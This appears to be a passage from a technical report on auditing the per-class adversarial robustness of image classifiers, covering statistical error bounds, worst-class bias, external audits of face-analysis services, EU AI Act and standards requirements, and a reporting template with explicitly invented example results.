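The range can grow because strong classes gain more accuracy than weak ones or because weak classes lose accuracy. Suppose a network's robust accuracy is 20% for cats and 60% for trucks, a range of 40 points. A second network with 30% and 80% has a range of 50 points, and so does a third with 10% and 60%. Compared with the first network, the second is better for both classes, while the third is worse for cats and no better for trucks.

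In Shah and colleagues' results, models with higher averages mostly resemble the second network. Their worst-class scores are also higher, so these results don't suggest that improving the average harms the weakest class. Ma and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell for cats and deer, but only under a weak attack. The evidence from randomized smoothing is clearer. When Mohapatra and colleagues raised the noise level from 0.12 to 0.50, the average certified radius over all pictures rose, while accuracy on the worst class fell sharply.

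Adversarial training can also help and harm the same class. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, cats gained 17.3 points of robust accuracy but lost 23.5 points of clean accuracy. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often attackers alter the pictures. If they alter a share p of them, the adversarially trained network labels more cats correctly only if

17.3p > 23.5(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 58%. For automobiles, which gained 65.7 points under attack and lost only 4.3 without one, the threshold is about 6%. If attackers altered a fifth of all pictures, adversarial training would therefore improve overall accuracy on automobiles and reduce it on cats.

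## What an audit can establish about a failing class

An auditor tests each class on a limited number of images to estimate how the classifier treats all images of that class. Chance can make any class's score too high or too low. The lowest score in a profile tends to be too low, because the class that comes last is often one whose test images happened to be harder than is typical for that class.

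### How precise a class score is

The limit of 0.069 that Shah and colleagues give for the error in each CIFAR-10 class score comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent values that lie between known limits. If a class has n pictures and every local score lies between 0 and b, the chance that the measured average is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²/b²).

For the GREAT Score, b is √(π/2), so b² is π/2. To cover all K classes at once, Shah and colleagues add up the K chances of error. Setting the total to δ and solving for ε gives

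ε = √(π ln(2K/δ) / 4n).

The limit for the range is twice this. With δ at 5%, the limits are:

| Classes | Pictures per class | Limit for each class score | Limit for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | ±0.069 | ±0.137 |
| 10 | 11,800 | ±0.020 | ±0.040 |
| 1,000 | 50 | ±0.41 | ±0.82 |

The first row describes the CIFAR-10 test set, and the last row describes the ImageNet validation set. Shah and colleagues call their CIFAR-10 estimates tight, but three of the 17 models, including Wu2020, have a range below 0.137, so by this calculation the classes within each of those models could all be equally strong. A precision of ±0.02 would require almost 12 times as many images as the CIFAR-10 test set contains. On ImageNet, the limit for a single class is about a third of the scale.

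These limits are wider than they need to be. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread, in which half of the pictures score 0 and half score 1.253, giving a standard deviation of 0.63. A class with a low average can't be that spread out, because values between 0 and b with mean m have a variance of at most m(b − m). For dogs in Wu2020, with a mean of 0.047, the standard deviation is at most about 0.24. An ordinary large-sample interval that allows for ten classes is then ±0.021 instead of ±0.069.

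Doubling the limit for the range is also wasteful, since it assumes that the two class scores are both wrong by the maximum amount, in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between two classes, and allowing for all 45 pairs, gives

√(π ln(90/δ) / 2n) = 0.109.

Wu2020 has the smallest range of the 17 models, 0.111, which is just above this limit. So for every model, the pictures show that the highest-scoring class differs from the lowest.

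An auditor who doesn't want to rely on large-sample approximations can use an empirical Bernstein bound, which holds for any number of pictures and uses the measured spread of the scores instead of the largest possible spread. If the local scores in each of ten classes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound with 1,000 pictures per class is ±0.031.

Shah and colleagues leave tighter bounds for the worst-class score and the Gini coefficient as open questions. The limit for class scores also gives a simple limit for the worst-class score. If every measured class score is within 0.069 of its true value, the lowest measured score is within 0.069 of the lowest true score. For the Gini coefficient, an auditor can use the bootstrap, redrawing the pictures of each class at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the coefficient varies.

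Certified accuracy is easier to handle because each picture either passes or fails. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, gives a 95% range of 21% to 46% if 16 of 50 pictures pass, and 29% to 35% if 320 of 1,000 do. All these intervals assume that the test pictures are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on, so they don't cover pictures from a different camera or country.

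### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a classifier has a true certified accuracy of 50% in each of ten classes, and an auditor tests 50 pictures per class. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The lowest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, and the highest is equally far above it. The auditor would typically report a worst class at 39% and a range of 22 points, even though all ten classes are equally robust. With 1,000 pictures per class, the figures would be 47.6% and 5 points.

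*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* also used 50 pictures per class. Its baseline had a certified accuracy of 60% overall and 32% in the worst class, and chance can't explain that gap. If every class had a true accuracy of 60%, the lowest score would average about 49%, and the probability of any class scoring 32% or less would be under one in a thousand. The size of the true gap is less certain, because the worst class's score may be low partly by chance. If two classes both had a true accuracy of 36%, for example, the lower of their two scores would average about 32%.

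With the penalty that Jin and colleagues propose, the classifier certified five more pictures in the worst class than the baseline did. Suppose the worst class was the same for both, and the new classifier certified every picture the baseline did plus five more. If gains and losses were equally likely, all five changes would go in the same direction one time in 16, so this result alone is weak evidence. It is more convincing that the worst class improved in all 18 comparisons in which the baseline certified any pictures. But these comparisons share pictures and use related networks, so they count for much less than 18 independent tests.

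Chance also affects comparisons between models, because it lowers the worst class's score more when several classes have similar accuracy. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 40% for one class and 70% for the other nine, while model B has 50% for all ten. With 50 pictures per class, the lowest score would average about 40% for A and 39% for B. The models would look about equally good, although B's true worst-class accuracy is 10 points higher. Comparing the lowest scores can therefore understate the benefit of a method that evens out accuracy across classes.

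For Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, Jin and colleagues picked the class with the worst baseline results and scored it on 50 pictures. At a radius of 0.05, the penalty raised its certified accuracy from 12% to 18%, or from six pictures to nine. Picking the lowest of 200 classes creates a larger bias than picking the lowest of fewer classes. If every class had a true accuracy of 50% and 50 test pictures, the lowest score would average about 31%. On new pictures, that class would score about 50% without any change to the classifier.

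Jin and colleagues don't state whether they picked the class and scored it on the same pictures. If they did, part of the gain could be regression to the mean, though probably a small part, since pictures that are hard for the baseline are usually also hard for a fine-tuned version of it. The new classifier may also have a different worst class, since another class could have fallen below 18%.

An auditor can avoid a downward bias by choosing the worst class on one set of pictures and measuring it on another. With CIFAR-10, the auditor could use 500 pictures per class to find the worst class and the other 500 to score it. A score near 50% would have a margin of error of 4.4 points. The auditor might still choose the second-worst class by mistake, so the score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen class but, on average, slightly too high for the true worst class. With only 50 pictures per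 class, splitting them in half leaves a margin of error of about 20 points.

### Passing or failing a minimum

Auditors often need to know only whether every class reaches a minimum level, such as a certified accuracy of 30%. An auditor may mistakenly pass a model that has a failing class, or report that a class fails when it doesn't.

The two errors need different safeguards. To pass a model, the auditor can test each class separately with a 5% risk of error, however many classes there are. A model with a failing class passes only if that class passes its test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. To declare that a class fails, the auditor needs a stricter test, because searching all the classes for a low score creates more chances for error. With ten classes, each test should have a risk of only 0.5%.

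| Pictures per class | Model passes if every class scores at least | A class fails if it scores at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 32.5% | 26.2% |

Between these limits, the auditor can't decide without more pictures. Small samples also make it hard for a good model to pass. If all ten classes had a true accuracy of 50%, well above the minimum, a model tested on 50 pictures per class would pass only about a third of the time.

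If a network mislabels all 50 ImageNet pictures of a class, its true accuracy on that class could still be as high as 18%, after allowing for the search through all 1,000 classes. The result shows a serious weakness but doesn't prove that the accuracy is zero.

### Auditing a service from outside

Companies often let outsiders use a classifier without giving them access to the network. The six face-analysis services that Li and colleagues audited returned only confidences for "male" and "female". These are the full GREAT Scores from that audit:

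| Service | Old | Young | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaFace | 0.950 | 0.662 | 0.547 | 0.973 |
| Inferdo | 0.707 | 0.487 | 0.458 | 0.669 |
| ARSA-Technology | 1.033 | 0.958 | 0.739 | 1.082 |
| DeepFace | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Baidu | 1.097 | 1.029 | 0.931 | 1.134 |
| Luxand | 1.091 | 0.912 | 0.673 | 1.010 |

Li and colleagues prove a sampling bound, but it requires about 111 times as many pictures as Hoeffding's inequality for the same precision. With the audit's 500 faces per group, their bound limits the error only to ±0.80. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the 12 gaps between old and young faces or between faces with and without glasses, gives ±0.139 if the groups are independent samples. All the gaps are larger than this except the age gaps for ARSA-Technology and Baidu, so most of the differences in score are not due to chance.

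The cause of these gaps is less clear. Li and colleagues took the correct labels from another classifier instead of from people, so a mislabeled face scores zero if the service classifies it correctly. Wrong labels could explain BetaFace's whole age gap only if that classifier mislabeled about 30% of the young faces and none of the old ones. This is unlikely, but a smaller error rate could explain part of the gap.

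Reporting ordinary accuracy next to each robustness score would show whether errors the model makes without an attack explain a low score. The published table doesn't separate the two classes, "male" and "female", so one could score much lower than the other within every group.

The scores don't show that one service is more robust than another, because they are not valid certificates and depend on how each service scales its confidences. The Square Attack check on DeepFace, with a perturbation limit of 2 and 100 queries, also agreed with the order of the scores for age. Accuracy under attack was 84.4% for old faces and 72.6% for young ones. Li and colleagues did not report such a check for the other five services. An attack with only 100 queries is weak, so accuracy under a stronger one could be much lower.

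An auditor could instead use randomized smoothing, which needs only the labels a service returns. With 1,000 noisy copies of each face, the certified radius could reach about 2.5 times the noise level. Testing 2,000 faces would take two million queries, compared with 2,000 for the GREAT Score. The certificate would cover only a version of the service that takes a majority vote over noisy copies, not the one customers use. A network that wasn't trained on noisy images would probably classify those copies poorly.

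An outside auditor can prove that a class is weak more easily than that it is robust. A small perturbation that changes a correct label proves that the service is vulnerable on that picture, and a high rate of such changes across a random sample of the class shows that the class is weak. To prove that the service resists every small perturbation, the auditor would normally need access to the network, or the provider would have to adopt a certified method such as smoothing.

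### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts to alter their outputs, including with adversarial examples. It sets no numerical minimum and doesn't require separate scores for each class. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people, but these groups are usually not the classes that the system predicts.

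Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include biometric categorisation, which could cover services that infer sex from faces. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

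The details will come mainly from harmonised standards. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The European Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. In October 2025, the European standards bodies decided to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)).

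The standard closest to this subject, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It covers cybersecurity and supports the part of Article 15 on attacks. Its contents include adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It defines model evasion as an attack that alters correct behaviour "on specific input or classes of inputs", so an attack on one weak class falls within its subject. But neither its scope nor its definitions require a score for each class. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

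The robustness standard is at an earlier stage than the quality management standard, which has been in force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of DIN's project for the robustness part.

International standards come closer to requiring a breakdown. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the second part covers formal methods for proving robustness properties (Genorma, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*). The draft of the third part, on statistical methods, requires evaluators to test "each part of the domain" against its own threshold, set before the assessment (ISO/IEC, 2025). The domain is the set of inputs the system is meant to handle. An organisation could treat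 each class as a part of the domain and would then need a threshold for every class, but the draft doesn't require this. Any breakdown needs a justification, so that evaluators can't skew the result by choosing convenient groups.

One of the draft's methods could hide a failing class even in a class-by-class evaluation, because it measures how much performance drops under difficult conditions. With a limit of 15 points, a class that falls from 10% clean accuracy to 0% robust accuracy would pass, while one that falls from 95% to 75% would fail. An auditor who uses this method should therefore also set a minimum robust accuracy.

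The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version says that accuracy measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data, but it doesn't require robustness scores for each class. An organisation that wants these scores has to require them itself, for instance in a contract.

### A reporting template

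The following example uses invented results for a smoothed classifier with four classes and 1,000 test pictures per class. The intervals hold for all four classes at once with 95% confidence.

| Class | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Interval | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 62% | 38% | 34% to 42% | 45% |
| Dog | 66% | 44% | 40% to 48% | 51% |
| Car | 88% | 74% | 70% to 77% | 79% |
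| Truck | 87% | 72% | 68% to 75% | 77% |

Clean accuracy shows how much of a class's weakness exists without an attack. The attack has to target the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, and use the same images and perturbation limit as the certificate. The auditor can then check each certified image, and if the attack changes the labels of more than a very few, the certificate or the software is faulty.

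Because absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions, the report needs both, and the relative gap should cover failures as well as successes. The rest of the report for this classifier would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier tested | Smoothed network with a noise level of 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies per picture |
| Perturbations | L2 length up to 0.25 |
| Pictures | Official test set, 1,000 per class, none left out |
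| Type of certificate | Randomized smoothing, valid for the smoothed classifier only, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per picture |
| Attack cross-check | Name and settings of the attack; it changed the label of 0 of the 2,280 certified pictures |
| Worst class | Cats, chosen on 500 pictures per class; certified accuracy of 39% on the other 500 (35% to 43%) |
| Absolute gap | Cars minus cats on the second 500 pictures: 35 points (29 to 41) |
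| Relative gap | Cars certified 1.9 times as often as cats; cats left uncertified 2.3 times as often as cars |
| Minimum set in advance | 30% certified accuracy in every class: passed |
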